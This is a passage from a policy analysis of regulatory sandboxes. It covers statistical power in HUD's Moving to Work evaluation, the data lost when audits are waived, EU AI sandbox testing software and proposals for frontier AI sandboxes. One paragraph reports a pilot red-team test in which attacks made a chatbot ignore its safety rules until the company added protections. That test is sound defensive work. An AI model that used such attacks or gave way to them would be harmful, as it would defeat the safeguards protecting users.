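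Geyer and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the three main measures. They published p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if the exemption did nothing) but not intervals, so the ranges in the last column are rough calculations from the p-values.

| Main measure, 2023 | Compared with | Invited agencies | Others, adjusted | Difference | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
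|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost per household | Controls from the lottery | $734 | $699 | +$35 | 0.69 | −$140 to +$210 |
| Monthly cost per household | Matched agencies | $734 | $752 | −$18 | 0.49 | −$70 to +$35 |
| Yearly household earnings | Matched agencies | $26,037 | $25,047 | +$990 | 0.17 | −$400 to +$2,400 |
| Voucher households in low-poverty areas | Matched agencies | 31.6% | 32.2% | −0.7 points | 0.61 | −3.4 to +2.0 points |

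An appendix to the evaluation gives the first p-value as 0.76, which would make that interval wider still.

Only the cost result comes from the lottery comparison. HUD's existing database rejected some records that the new waivers allowed, so seven exempt agencies had incomplete tenant data for 2023. The evaluators left all seven out of the earnings analysis and five of them out of the neighbourhood analysis. All seven were using their waivers and may have been among the more ambitious agencies. Dropping them while keeping all ten controls would have compared the less active exempt agencies with the full control group. For these two measures, the evaluators instead used a matched analysis, which let them drop each missing agency along with the three agencies matched to it. The estimate may still be too low because it omits some of the agencies that had changed the most.

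The early cost figures show how noisy such comparisons can be. In 2021, the invited agencies cost $153 a month more per household than the controls, after adjustment. Hardly any agency had used a waiver by then, so the waivers can't have caused much of that gap. The gap fell to $88 in 2022 and $35 in 2023, which doesn't establish growing savings. The invited agencies' costs rose by only 4.3% over the two years, against about 18% in both of the other groups, but the difference in trends was not statistically significant.

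They also examined many secondary measures, including 38 on housing choice alone. At the 10% threshold they used, about four of the 38 would look significant by chance, and six did. One of the six was public housing occupancy, which was 91% at the invited agencies and 98% at their matches. That difference alone could easily be chance. But GAO had also found lower occupancy at the older and much larger participants, using different years and a different match, so the difference deserves a follow-up.

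By 2023, invited agencies were also receiving $98 a month more in federal funding per household than the controls and $63 more than the matched agencies, though joining brings no extra money from HUD. The evaluators could not explain the gap and thought it might be chance, but it appeared in both comparisons and in 2022 as well.

### What ten controls can detect

A result of "no significant effect" means little until one knows how large an effect the study could have found. The usual yardstick is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size is likely to find. For a comparison of two groups of agencies, it is approximately

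2.8 × √(1/33 + 1/10) ≈ 1.0

The result is in standard deviations, which measure how much agencies ordinarily differ from one another. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for testing at the 5% level in both directions, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Counting only the 31 agencies that joined gives the same answer after rounding.

An effect of one standard deviation would be very large, enough to move an agency from the median to about the 84th percentile. An agency's past costs are a good guide to its future costs, so adjusting for them makes smaller effects detectable. If earlier data explain three quarters of the variance between agencies, the unexplained standard deviation and the minimum detectable effect both fall by half, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5.

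Turnham and colleagues assumed this. They put the standard deviation of monthly costs at $279 per home, half of which is about $140. Their own figure was $129 because they used a looser 10% test, and they noted that this was 31% of the average cost at small agencies. With the 99 matched agencies, the figure fell to $70.

The lottery was less precise than planned. A difference of $35 with a p-value of 0.69 implies a standard error, the typical size of chance error, of about $87. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of more than $240 a month, about a third of what the control group spent.

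Could the waivers have moved costs by anything like that much? Consider the minimum rent, which eight agencies had the power to change and several raised from $50 a month to $130. Among the agencies with usable data, the share of households paying the minimum or less ran from 3.8% to 17.3%. Even at the top of that range, an extra $80 from each of them comes to less than $14 a month when spread over all households:

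0.173 × $80 ≈ $13.84

The study would have needed to be many times more sensitive to detect the effect of a change that small. The most common changes were even smaller, such as letting tenants certify their own savings up to $50,000.

Splitting the 43 agencies evenly would not have made the study sensitive enough, since the smallest effect it could detect would still have been about 0.85 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/22 + 1/21)). With the 100 applicants HUD had hoped for, 30 invited and 70 as controls, it would have been about 0.6, or 0.3 with good earlier data. The number of agencies is the main constraint, and careful analysis afterwards cannot make up for having too few.

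The lottery rules out only very large changes in cost, in either direction. The comparison with matched agencies narrows the range considerably. If the match is sound, the exemptions did not raise costs by more than about 5% or cut them by more than about 9% in their early years. That is reassuring for anyone who feared that small agencies would waste the money, and HUD has cited the evaluation as reassurance. But the evaluation does not show that the exemptions had no effect. The data are also consistent with a $2,400 rise in a household's yearly earnings, nearly 10%, which would delight most housing officials.

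The evaluators had not said beforehand what size of effect would matter for policy, so readers could not check whether the intervals ruled it out. In an afternoon, a designer can work out what saving or harm would change the decision and compare it with the minimum detectable effect. If the study can't detect an effect that small, it needs more participants, a more sensitive measure or a narrower question.

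A narrower question would have helped here. Congress wanted each expansion group to test one specific policy change, but for this group HUD counted any use of the programme's freedoms as that change. Some agencies paid bonuses to landlords, which may widen tenants' choices, while others attached more vouchers to particular buildings, which may narrow them. The average effect across these agencies could be close to zero even if each policy had an effect. HUD's choice makes sense if the question is whether small agencies should have broad freedom, since in practice each would use it differently. But this design makes it very hard to learn which freedoms are worth having.

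### Who volunteers

The lottery made the two groups comparable with each other, but not with small housing agencies in general. More than 2,000 agencies were eligible for the first cohort, but only 43 qualified agencies applied. The agencies that joined had an average of 523 homes and vouchers, twice the average for other eligible agencies. About 30% were outside metropolitan areas, compared with 53% of the others.

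Starting with high performers makes sense if the aim is to protect tenants, because a badly run agency could do real damage with fewer rules. But their results show little about a rule's effects, since many rules exist for agencies that would behave badly without them. If a capable agency does well without an annual income check, HUD learns little about how a careless one would do. Utah also requires applicants to show that they have skill and money before it relaxes a rule, so its results will have the same limit.

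One remedy is to widen admission in stages. The regulator can admit strong applicants first and, if nothing goes wrong, admit ordinary ones under closer supervision before it considers repeal. The later groups need their own comparison groups, since the first group's results may not hold for them.

### When an experiment was the price of a waiver

US welfare policy avoided the shortage of participants by randomly assigning families to new or old rules. Since 1962, Section 1115 of the Social Security Act has let federal officials waive some welfare rules for state demonstrations. In the 1980s and 1990s, many states wanted to require work, limit how long a family could receive benefits or let parents keep more of their earnings. Federal officials worried that the waivers would cost them money, so they often agreed only if the state kept some randomly chosen families under the old rules and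 compared the two groups' costs and outcomes.

Researchers used the control group to measure the effects of the new rules. The federal government used it to estimate what it would have spent without the waiver, so that the state could pay any excess. This gave budget officials, who might not have cared much about research, a reason to insist on the lottery.

Numbers were no longer a problem. With 1,000 families in each group, the minimum detectable effect is

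2.8 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.13

standard deviations, about an eighth of the figure for the housing lottery before any adjustment. A state could also afford more than two groups. Minnesota's programme let families on welfare keep more of their benefits when they found work, and made some parents attend employment services. Its evaluators assigned some families to the old rules, some to the financial incentive alone, and some to the incentive together with the compulsory services. Comparing the groups let them separate the effects of two reforms that most states introduced together, which HUD could not do at its housing agencies.

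Experiments of this kind measure a rule's effect on individuals while the surrounding system stays much the same, so they can miss wider effects. If a state announces on television that welfare is now temporary, families in the control group will hear it too, and some will act on it. And a reform that works for 1,000 families may do less for 100,000, who would all be looking for jobs at once.

### Designs for a pilot with a few firms

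AI pilots usually have too few firms to compare. Comparing three exempt firms with three others would give a minimum detectable effect of at least 2.3 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/3 + 1/3)), which is too large for the comparison to be useful. But each firm may handle thousands of prescriptions, loan applications or inspections, so a regulator can often compare cases instead of firms, as the welfare officials did.

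The easiest method is to run the old and new procedures on the same cases. In the imagined freight pilot, a camera system and a human inspector could each check every wagon without seeing the other's result, and another person could settle disagreements. Nolla Health's first phase in Utah, in which two physicians read each case, comes close to this. Each case serves as its own control, so the method needs no separate control group. It measures accuracy well, but it can't show what happens once the human is removed, when crews may grow careless or faults the inspector would have noticed by accident may be missed.

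To learn that, the regulator has to let some cases go ahead without the human check, and it should choose them at random. Utah could do this in its prescribing pilots when a company is ready to move from reviewing prescriptions before they are sent to reviewing them afterwards. The state could move a random half of the requests to the new arrangement and keep the rest under the old one for a while. The physicians are already in place, and patients in the control group get the more cautious service.

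Suppose physicians wrongly renew 1% of prescriptions and the AI wrongly renews 2%. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

2.8² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

A company with 2,000 requests a month would finish the test in just over two months. If the rates of harm were 0.1% and 0.2%, each group would need about 23,500 requests and the test would take nearly two years. Pooling cases from several companies would shorten tests for rare harms, but the regulator would have to make all the companies record harm in the same way.

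Companies may object to withholding a product from half their users, and patients may dislike a lottery. These objections are weaker when places are limited anyway, because drawing lots is then at least as fair as first come, first served. Patients should be told about the lottery and be able to decline.

Some exemptions can't be given to some users and withheld from others. If a state stops disciplining physicians who rely on an AI, the physicians may become less careful with every patient, including those in the control group. In such cases, a regulator can have firms, clinics or product lines start at different times, in random order, and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Because the regulator has chosen both groups, selection bias is much less of a concern.

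The number of firms still matters. Three firms can start one after another in only six different orders, so even the most favourable pattern would turn up by luck one time in six. Four firms have 24 possible orders, enough to pass a 5% test but only with the most favourable pattern, and five have 120. Staggering the start across one company's many clinics, or across a dozen groups of medicines, may work better than staggering it across a handful of companies. Once everyone has started, no comparison group is left, so slow harms can go undetected.

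| Design | What it can show | Smallest practical size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both procedures on the same cases | Whether the AI's decisions are as accurate | One firm | No information about life without the human check |
| Lottery among users or cases | Whether outcomes differ without the human check | One firm with a few thousand cases | Effects that spill over to the control group |
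| Random order of starts | What the exemption does to a whole firm or site | Four or five firms, sites or product groups | No comparison after the last start |
| Matching with outsiders | Whether participants differ from similar firms | Dozens of firms, or user records from a few | Unmeasured differences |

If a company retunes its system during the test, as Doctronic may, the comparison combines results from two versions of the product. The agreement can require the company to keep the same version, apart from urgent safety fixes, until it has enough cases, or to treat each major version as a new test.

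All of this has to be in the agreement before the pilot opens. HUD could keep its ten controls in the evaluation because it had made them promise, when they applied, to take part. If a regulator waits until the exemption is running, the firms will already have what they wanted, and everyone who might have been in the control group will already be using the product.

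## What is lost when the audit is waived too

A lottery or a matched comparison works only if someone measures exempt and ordinary participants in the same way, and standard audits often provide that measurement. Participants still have good reasons to ask for relief from audits, which take time and include some questions that make little sense once the relevant rule is waived.

A regulator that waives the audit may lose one or more of three things: a common measure for exempt and ordinary organisations, a check on what participants report about themselves, and a warning when something goes wrong. Moving to Work is a useful test because HUD kept some of its standard audits, dropped others and left gaps that federal auditors have since examined.

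### A measure that covers everyone

HUD normally grades public housing agencies under two systems. The Public Housing Assessment System combines scores for an agency's buildings, finances, management and use of repair grants into one grade, from "high performer" down to "troubled". The Section Eight Management Assessment Program grades how an agency runs its vouchers.

HUD gives the original Moving to Work agencies no overall grade for public housing, although it still inspects their buildings and scores the condition. HUD's *Operations Notice for the Expansion of the Moving to Work Demonstration Program* (2020) sets the terms for agencies that joined later and for any original agency that switches to them. Under the notice, HUD grades an agency's public housing and vouchers only if the agency opts in. HUD says some of the freedoms it grants make the ordinary grades hard to interpret, and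 it promised a separate, mandatory assessment. Meanwhile, it follows the component scores for public housing. For vouchers, it tracks how many an agency uses, and the agency itself certifies that the homes meet HUD's quality standards.

An exempt agency also keeps the grade it held when it joined. Only high performers may join the expansion, so newcomers start with a top grade under at least one of the systems and keep it until the new assessment arrives. Participation lasts 20 years. HUD's *Request for Applications under the Moving to Work Demonstration Program* (2026), which offers the last place for a small agency, still requires the high grade and still applies the terms of the 2020 notice. An agency that joined in 2021 may still be rated a high performer for work it did before it used any waivers. A grade that old is arguably worse than none, because readers will assume it describes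 the agency now.

Research loses less than it seems, because an overall grade mixes repairs, bookkeeping and management, so even a large gap in grades between exempt and ordinary agencies would be hard to explain. The building inspections are more informative, and HUD kept them, which is probably why the Urban Institute could compare public housing quality at the two kinds of agency.

The agencies' certificates don't allow the same comparison for voucher homes. The 2020 notice also lets agencies inspect voucher homes less often and drop the rule that an outsider must inspect the ones the agency owns. An agency that drops that rule inspects its own property and certifies the result to HUD.

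Some rules produce data even though they don't look like audits. An agency records a tenant's earnings when it checks the tenant's income, and one of the most popular waivers lets it check less often. HUD has adjusted its income verification system so that these agencies' records stay valid for 40 months. If an agency spreads its checks evenly over time, the average record is six months old when it checks every year and 18 months old when it checks every three years. If earnings rise by 5% a year, tenants checked every three years will appear to earn about 5% less than tenants with the same pay who are checked every year. The evaluation of small agencies estimated a gain in earnings of $990, or 4%. A lag like this could hide an effect of that size unless the analysts corrected for it.

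HUD also keeps exempt agencies' tenant records separate from other agencies' records, and the expansion agencies use another version of the form. A comparison can still work if the important fields match. Missing records are a bigger problem. The evaluators of the small agencies had to drop the lottery comparison for earnings because of them.

### A check on what participants report

Between May 2024 and May 2025, auditors from HUD's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined how the department oversees the 39 original agencies. For *HUD Needs to Improve Its Oversight of Moving To Work* (2026), they ranked the agencies by risk and read the 2020 to 2022 annual reports of the three with the highest risk, nine reports in all. They also asked for the records behind eight changes those three had made to their rent and income rules.

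Four of the nine reports contained errors about "local, nontraditional" households, the families an agency helps outside the ordinary programmes. One agency's count was too high because its contractor had mistakenly included ordinary voucher homes. Nobody can work out the right figure, because the agency never obtained the contractor's records and the contractor no longer has them. The other agency's contractor mixed the agency's money with other funds, so the agency could not tell which households its money had housed. The agency had also counted homes from a different programme by mistake.

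These households were a small part of both agencies' work, and less than 1% of the families at one of them, so the errors did not affect whether the agencies served enough families. Such errors could matter more at expansion agencies, which may spend up to 10% of their voucher subsidy money on nontraditional help without HUD's approval, and more with it.

The agency with the inflated numbers had also served too few families in 2020 and 2021. HUD's own monitoring caught the shortfall, and HUD agreed a corrective plan with the agency and confirmed that it met the requirement in 2022. The inflated figures, in the reports for 2021 and 2022, made the agency look slightly better while HUD was checking for a recovery. They were too small to change whether it met the requirement, and OIG treats them as a mistake, but it took an outside audit to find them.

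Two of the three agencies also had gaps in their records for the rent and income changes. One could not show which households its two changes covered, so the auditors had no files to review. The agency said it considered every tenant for both changes, but one change set different schedules for wage earners and for elderly and disabled people on fixed incomes, so the agency needed to know which group each tenant was in. Another agency had missing or incomplete records for two years. The auditors reported no such gaps at the third.

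HUD had the power to find all this. Its contract with the original agencies provides for at least one formal visit a year to confirm the activities they report, and gives HUD access to files, homes, staff and residents. According to HUD's *Moving to Work Standard Agreement* page, one purpose of the contract is to ensure that agencies report outcomes so HUD can evaluate the effects on residents. But travel money was short, and HUD visited about every two years on average. During visits, its staff discussed policy and gave advice but had no time to look at supporting documents. HUD also doesn't require agencies to correct reports it has accepted, although Congress and the public can read them online.

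OIG chose the three riskiest agencies and warns against projecting its results to the other 36, so the 44% is not an estimate for them. All four bad reports came from two of the three. The finding about HUD applies more widely, because HUD oversaw all 39 agencies in much the same way. A similar error at any of them would probably have gone unnoticed too.

HUD accepted the recommendations. Its main remedy is to judge agencies by data from its own "established and reliable" systems, which it expects will remove much of the need for checking. This would spare agencies a lot of paperwork, and HUD OIG found the data good enough for its own purposes, though it did not test them in detail. But the agencies enter most of the data themselves, and someone still has to compare those entries with other records, even if a database makes that easier than a written report does. The systems also have no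 fields for nontraditional households, and HUD told the auditors that the systems are so old that adding new fields might make them fail.

HUD still requires each expansion agency to hire an independent accountant to audit its finances every year, and it follows up on the findings. The audit can show whether the agency spent and recorded its money properly, but not whether tenants found work or moved somewhere better.

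### A warning when something goes wrong

The arithmetic for a clean run of 250 prescriptions extends to any number of cases, and gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after a clean record. If each case has a chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

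The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean cases, the bound is 0.3%, because any higher true rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

This assumes that someone notices every harm. If the reporting catches only one harm in five, the bound becomes five times higher, or 1.5%. At 2,000 cases a month, that raises the bound from 6 harms a month to 30.

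| Clean cases | Reporting catches every harm | Catches half | Catches one in five | Catches one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.6% |

The share of harms that get reported can matter more than the number of cases. When no harms are found, a pilot with 10,000 cases that would catch one harm in twenty proves less than a pilot with 1,000 cases that would catch them all. An auditor who finds no harms in 200 randomly chosen files, and misses none, can put an upper limit of 1.5% on the harm rate. A pilot with 1,000 cases and no reported harms gives the same limit if the company hears of one harm in five.

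An auditor can also estimate what share of harms the company reports. If the auditor finds ten harms in a sample and the company had reported two of them, its reporting catches about one in five. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but that is still better than a guess. Without an outside check, nobody knows which column of the table applies.

The cases also have to be independent, and with software they often aren't. Suppose a system renews 1,000 prescriptions for 20 drugs and treats everyone on the same drug in the same way. A flaw in how it handles one drug would affect everyone who takes that drug. The pilot therefore provides only 20 independent tests for such flaws. Even with a clean record, the system could handle up to 14% of similar drugs badly, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14).

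Audits don't always give an early warning. An inspector who visits once a year may arrive 11 months after the trouble starts. OIG found errors in 2020 reports four years later, and GAO had already shown how far behind HUD was in reading such reports. Incident reports, such as those Utah requires within 24 hours, are much faster. But they cover only what the company hears about, so a pilot needs outside checks too.

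In Moving to Work, HUD stopped grading the exempt agencies but kept collecting their occupancy figures, so it can still spot a problem and act on it. Under the 2020 notice, HUD may require a recovery plan from an agency that fills less than 96% of its public housing. In the evaluation of small agencies, occupancy at the exempt agencies was 91% in 2023.

The same data would also miss harm to families that lose their assistance. Agencies that apply for the place HUD advertised in 2026 must commit to work requirements, time limits or both for adults who are neither elderly nor disabled. HUD's database covers assisted households, so if a family reaches a time limit, loses its assistance and becomes homeless a year later, the database will not show it. To find out, HUD would have to follow former tenants through other records, such as those of homeless shelters. HUD says that the evaluation will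 require little of the agencies and last no more than five years, a quarter of the length of their exemption.

### The case for waiving the audit

Audits can penalise the change that a pilot is meant to test. HAI Group suggests that Moving to Work agencies may do badly on voucher use and administrative spending because of things they do well, such as adding services to vouchers or designing new kinds of help. Such an agency spends more on staff and issues fewer standard vouchers, so it would lose points twice under standard scoring for doing what HUD had allowed. A manager who expected a bad grade might also avoid trying anything new.

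This is a good argument against the grade, but it does not justify giving up the measurements, because HUD can collect a number without attaching a penalty to it, as it does with the component scores for public housing. HUD can also remove single items from a score. Suppose 10 of a score's 100 points are for checking incomes every year. An agency with permission to check every three years can earn at most 90, so HUD should leave that item out and score every agency, exempt or not, on the other 90 points.

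The cost to small participants is a more serious objection. The number of files an auditor must read barely depends on the company's size. Ruling out a harm rate above 1.5% takes about 200 cases with no harm found, whether a company has handled 2,000 cases or 200,000. The audit would cover 10% of the small company's work and 0.1% of the large one's. Small housing agencies already had trouble rewriting their policies and changing their software, and an extra audit might have persuaded some of them to stay out.

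A regulator can pay for the audit or spread one sample over several participants. If ten small companies use similar systems, an auditor could read 20 files from each. This costs less but can miss a company that harms its customers. If a company harms 10% of its customers, 20 files would show no harm about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and if it harms 2%, they would show none about two thirds of the time. The regulator would need to return to any company whose complaints look unusual.

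Critics also say that audits measure compliance and miss what happens to people. Parts of Moving to Work support this criticism. The law requires each agency to have a rent policy that encourages tenants to work. HUD counts any change to how an agency calculates rent as meeting this requirement, and the original agencies need only one approved policy for as long as they participate. One agency that OIG audited had raised its minimum rent from $50 to $75, which met the requirement. If HUD dropped this check, it would lose no evidence about whether tenants work more.

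Building inspections, by contrast, check outcomes, since a leaking roof affects the tenant whatever the agency's paperwork looks like. The number of families served is also an outcome. A regulator should therefore determine whether each audit covers results or procedures. It can give up a purely procedural audit with little loss if it has another way to detect false reports.

The strongest reason for relaxing standard audits is that a sandbox supervisor may learn more than an auditor would. Utah, for example, gives Doctronic more attention than most ordinary clinics get. But the supervisor looks closely only at participants, so it cannot tell whether their error rate is better or worse than other clinics'. It has also usually chosen the participants and wants the scheme to succeed. Close contact doesn't guarantee checking either. HUD's staff visited the agencies, knew them well and advised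 them for years without looking at the documents.

### What Europe is building in place of an audit

The EU's AI sandboxes are an example of what close supervision can produce when someone plans the evidence in advance. EU countries have until August 2027 to set one up, according to *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026). An earlier paper by Buscemi and colleagues divides a sandbox's life cycle into 29 activities and names someone responsible for each. The public authority checks that a company has the right safeguards, such as a risk procedure and control over its data. Technical experts, usually from outside the authority, test how the system behaves. The exit report draws on this work but does not replace the formal assessment that a high-risk system needs before sale, so a company that did well in the sandbox could still fail that assessment.

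According to the same paper, authorities might sometimes let companies postpone duties such as documentation and logging. This could be a relief for a start-up, but the authority would be giving up something important, because a later auditor would use the logs to find out what the system did.

The 2026 paper lists 11 requirements for the software that runs such tests. Different tools should report results in one shared format, so that an official can compare different companies' tests. The software should also keep a log that nobody can alter undetected. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. If the authority holds the final hash, any later change to an entry will be detectable because the recomputed hash won't match. The log can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that nothing was left out.

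Omitted tests are the harder problem. In the process that the researchers describe, the tester chooses the tests in consultation with the company, though the authority can insist on a minimum set. The company can therefore influence which tests are run and make an assessment look good by leaving one out. The software lists the selected tests in the report, so the authority can see what nobody tested. The researchers acknowledge that this reveals the conflict of interest without resolving it. An authority could go further by choosing the tests itself, at least for the most serious risks.

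The team tried part of its software in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare their sandboxes. EUSAIR acted as the authority, and the system tested was an Italian start-up's chatbot that helps organisations write data protection assessments. A tester from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology ran attacks designed to make the chatbot ignore its safety rules, and many worked. The company added protections, and the chatbot resisted more of the attacks in the next run. The results went into an appendix to the official exit report.

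An annual audit would probably have only recorded the weakness, whereas this one led to a repair within the same project. The evidence is still weaker than a regulator would want. The paper calls the improvement "observable" without giving the rates. The second run used the same kind of attacks that the company had just defended against, so it shows little about how the software would handle new kinds. The tester worked for the institute that helped build the software. The tests ran outside the part of the software that keeps the tamper-evident log, so the pilot produced no audit log.

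Evidence of this kind could give sandbox participants a common measure and make their records harder to change. It would not cover companies outside the sandbox unless they ran the same tests, which they could do because the software is free and open source. The tests also end at launch, so the authority would still need another way to hear about harm to real users.

### Sorting the rules before the pilot opens

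A regulator can avoid most of these losses by reviewing the request for relief one rule at a time. Applicants tend to list the rules that cost them money, and regulators tend to ask whether each is safe to lift. Someone also has to ask what the regulator learns from each rule.

1. List every rule that the exemption would lift, including duties to report, keep records and admit inspectors.
2. Mark each rule that produces data, even if its main purpose is something else.
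3. For each marked rule, keep it, or replace the data before lifting it.
4. Name someone independent to check the data.
5. Write down which records participants must keep, and for how long.

HUD negotiated each waiver separately in the late 1990s and could have drawn up something like the following table then.

| Rule to lift | Data it produces | Decision | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rent formula | None, if the agency records each rent | Lift | Accountant, from a sample of leases |
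| Yearly income check | Each tenant's earnings at a known date | Replace with wage records for all tenants on one date a year | HUD's research office |
| Separate budget for each grant | What each grant paid for | Replace with a code for each activity in the accounts | The agency's independent accountant |
| Overall performance grade | Buildings, finances and management on one scale | Keep the component scores; leave out items that clash with a waiver | HUD's inspectors |
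| Outside inspection of voucher homes the agency owns | Condition of the homes | Keep, for a random sample at least | An inspector hired by HUD |

Agencies would still have gained most of the freedom they wanted, including setting their own rents, visiting tenants less often to check incomes and moving money between programmes. The audit would have required some new accounting codes, access to wage records and a few inspections. It would have given HUD earnings measured on the same date everywhere and a way to trace the pooled money, which GAO later could not trace.

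When the regulator can't replace the data at a reasonable price, it can lift the rule for a random half of the cases, or accept a weaker result and say so before the pilot starts. It should not lift a rule that produces data merely because nobody objected by a deadline, as both bills in Congress would allow.

The checker must be independent of the participant and, as far as possible, of the office that recruited it. The checker should also choose the sample. Doctronic sends Utah a random selection of its cases each month, but the evidence would be stronger if the Office drew them, because a company that picks its own files can leave out unfavorable cases. Using access rights is expensive, so the regulator should fund the checking before it signs the exemption. If it can pay for 2,000 file reviews a year and needs 200 from each participant, it can admit ten participants.

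HUD's original agencies had a contractual duty to keep records, but one still believed it needed no documents because HUD's reporting rules did not require them. A general duty is therefore too vague. For each person or case, the agreement should require a record of the date, whether the relaxed rule applied, what the participant did and what happened next. It should also require contractors to hand over their records before they leave, since two of the three agencies in the OIG audit had relied on contractors for numbers that nobody could later support.

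Participants will still make mistakes, so the agreement should require them to correct published figures, mark each change and keep the old figure visible beside the new one. HUD told the auditors that it saw no value in updating old reports because each one describes a point in time, but a legislator who opens the 2021 report today will read the inflated number.

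## Sandboxes for frontier AI

HUD could choose which inspections to keep for its exempt agencies because it already inspected and graded ordinary agencies. No US regulator routinely inspects and grades frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Illinois will require the country's first independent audits of frontier developers in 2028. A sandbox that opened before then would have no ordinary audits to compare its results with.

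### The rules a frontier sandbox could relax

Illinois has the most demanding law. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The law also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

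The Illinois audit mainly covers procedures, so an auditor could find that a company had done everything the law requires and still know little about how often its models cause harm.

California and New York do not require independent audits. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks that set out how they assess and limit severe risks, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

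California has also passed two laws to expand outside checking of AI. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

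US federal policy on frontier AI relies mostly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is not binding, a company does not need a waiver to stop following it.

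Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to write and publish documents and to report incidents. HUD could waive its rent formula, which governs how agencies treat tenants, and keep inspecting the buildings. Frontier laws have hardly any rules of that kind, so a developer that asks for an exemption is mostly asking to publish less, report less or skip an audit. Such an exemption is nearly the same as an audit waiver. But if a frontier model renewed prescriptions in Utah, it would still need an agreement like Doctronic's, and the state could waive its licensing rule for that use while keeping the checks.

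### What companies and legislators have proposed

Few proposals for a frontier sandbox are specific. OpenAI (2025) made the most direct one in a March 2025 submission to the White House, asking for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, overseen by the Department of Commerce. The government would get "learnings and access, where appropriate". Participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who signed the submission, told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be "that you don’t have to go through the state stuff".

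OpenAI's submission uses "sandbox" in both its technical and regulatory senses. Federal agencies would set up "sandbox and testing capabilities" on their own secure premises, which sounds like an isolated test environment. They would also "create a sandbox for American start-ups", apparently with legal relief. (Engineers use the regulatory term too, as in the title of *KNOX*, a 2026 paper on a "hardware-assisted regulatory sandbox" for generative models.) OpenAI did not propose an end date, reporting schedule or measure of success. It acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

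Under an early version of California's SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and a certificate could have protected the developer if someone sued over a certified model, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Certification would have come before most of the harm. If a model passed in January and users found a dangerous flaw in June, the developer could still have had a legal advantage over people harmed in July. CIO Dive describes the law that Newsom signed as a framework for assessing whether AI systems comply with state law.

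The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that Congress has not passed, contains the narrowest exemption. The bill would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that first releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could postpone publication if it sends the report to the Commerce Department no later than that release. The exemption would end when the developer releases the model without those terms.

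| Proposal | Relief | Condition | Supervisor | What the supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | State rules on frontier model security; some liability | Joining a voluntary partnership | Commerce Department | "Learnings and access", with no schedule |
| Early version of SB 813 | Some protection in civil lawsuits | Certification | Private certifiers | The certifier's findings |
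| FRONTIER Act, confidential release | Postponed publication | Sending the report to the government first | Commerce Department | The full report |
| EU-level sandbox | Fines under the AI Act | Keeping to an agreed plan and following guidance in good faith | The EU's AI Office | Test results, summed up in an exit report |

Other bills would change the rules for every developer at once. The draft Great American AI Act pairs a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year override of state laws on AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The override would leave no companies under the state rules for comparison. If it also covers companies that stay out of the testing programme, the government would lose its best incentive for them to join.

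Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has drafted its own AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would replace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting with federal duties on the same subjects. The evidence would therefore still be collected, although the states might no longer see it.

The SANDBOX Act does not single out frontier models, but their developers could apply for its waivers. In *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, the AI Now Institute opposes both this act and the RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis on immunity from civil lawsuits. The institute argues that such bills work as a moratorium by blocking state AI laws. This argument fits the SANDBOX Act poorly because the act's waivers cover federal rules.

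### The AI Office's sandbox

The closest thing to a frontier sandbox in enacted law is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus, which lets the AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU had described the Commission's original plan as a sandbox that the Office "will set up as from 2028". The adopted provision uses "may" instead and gives no date.

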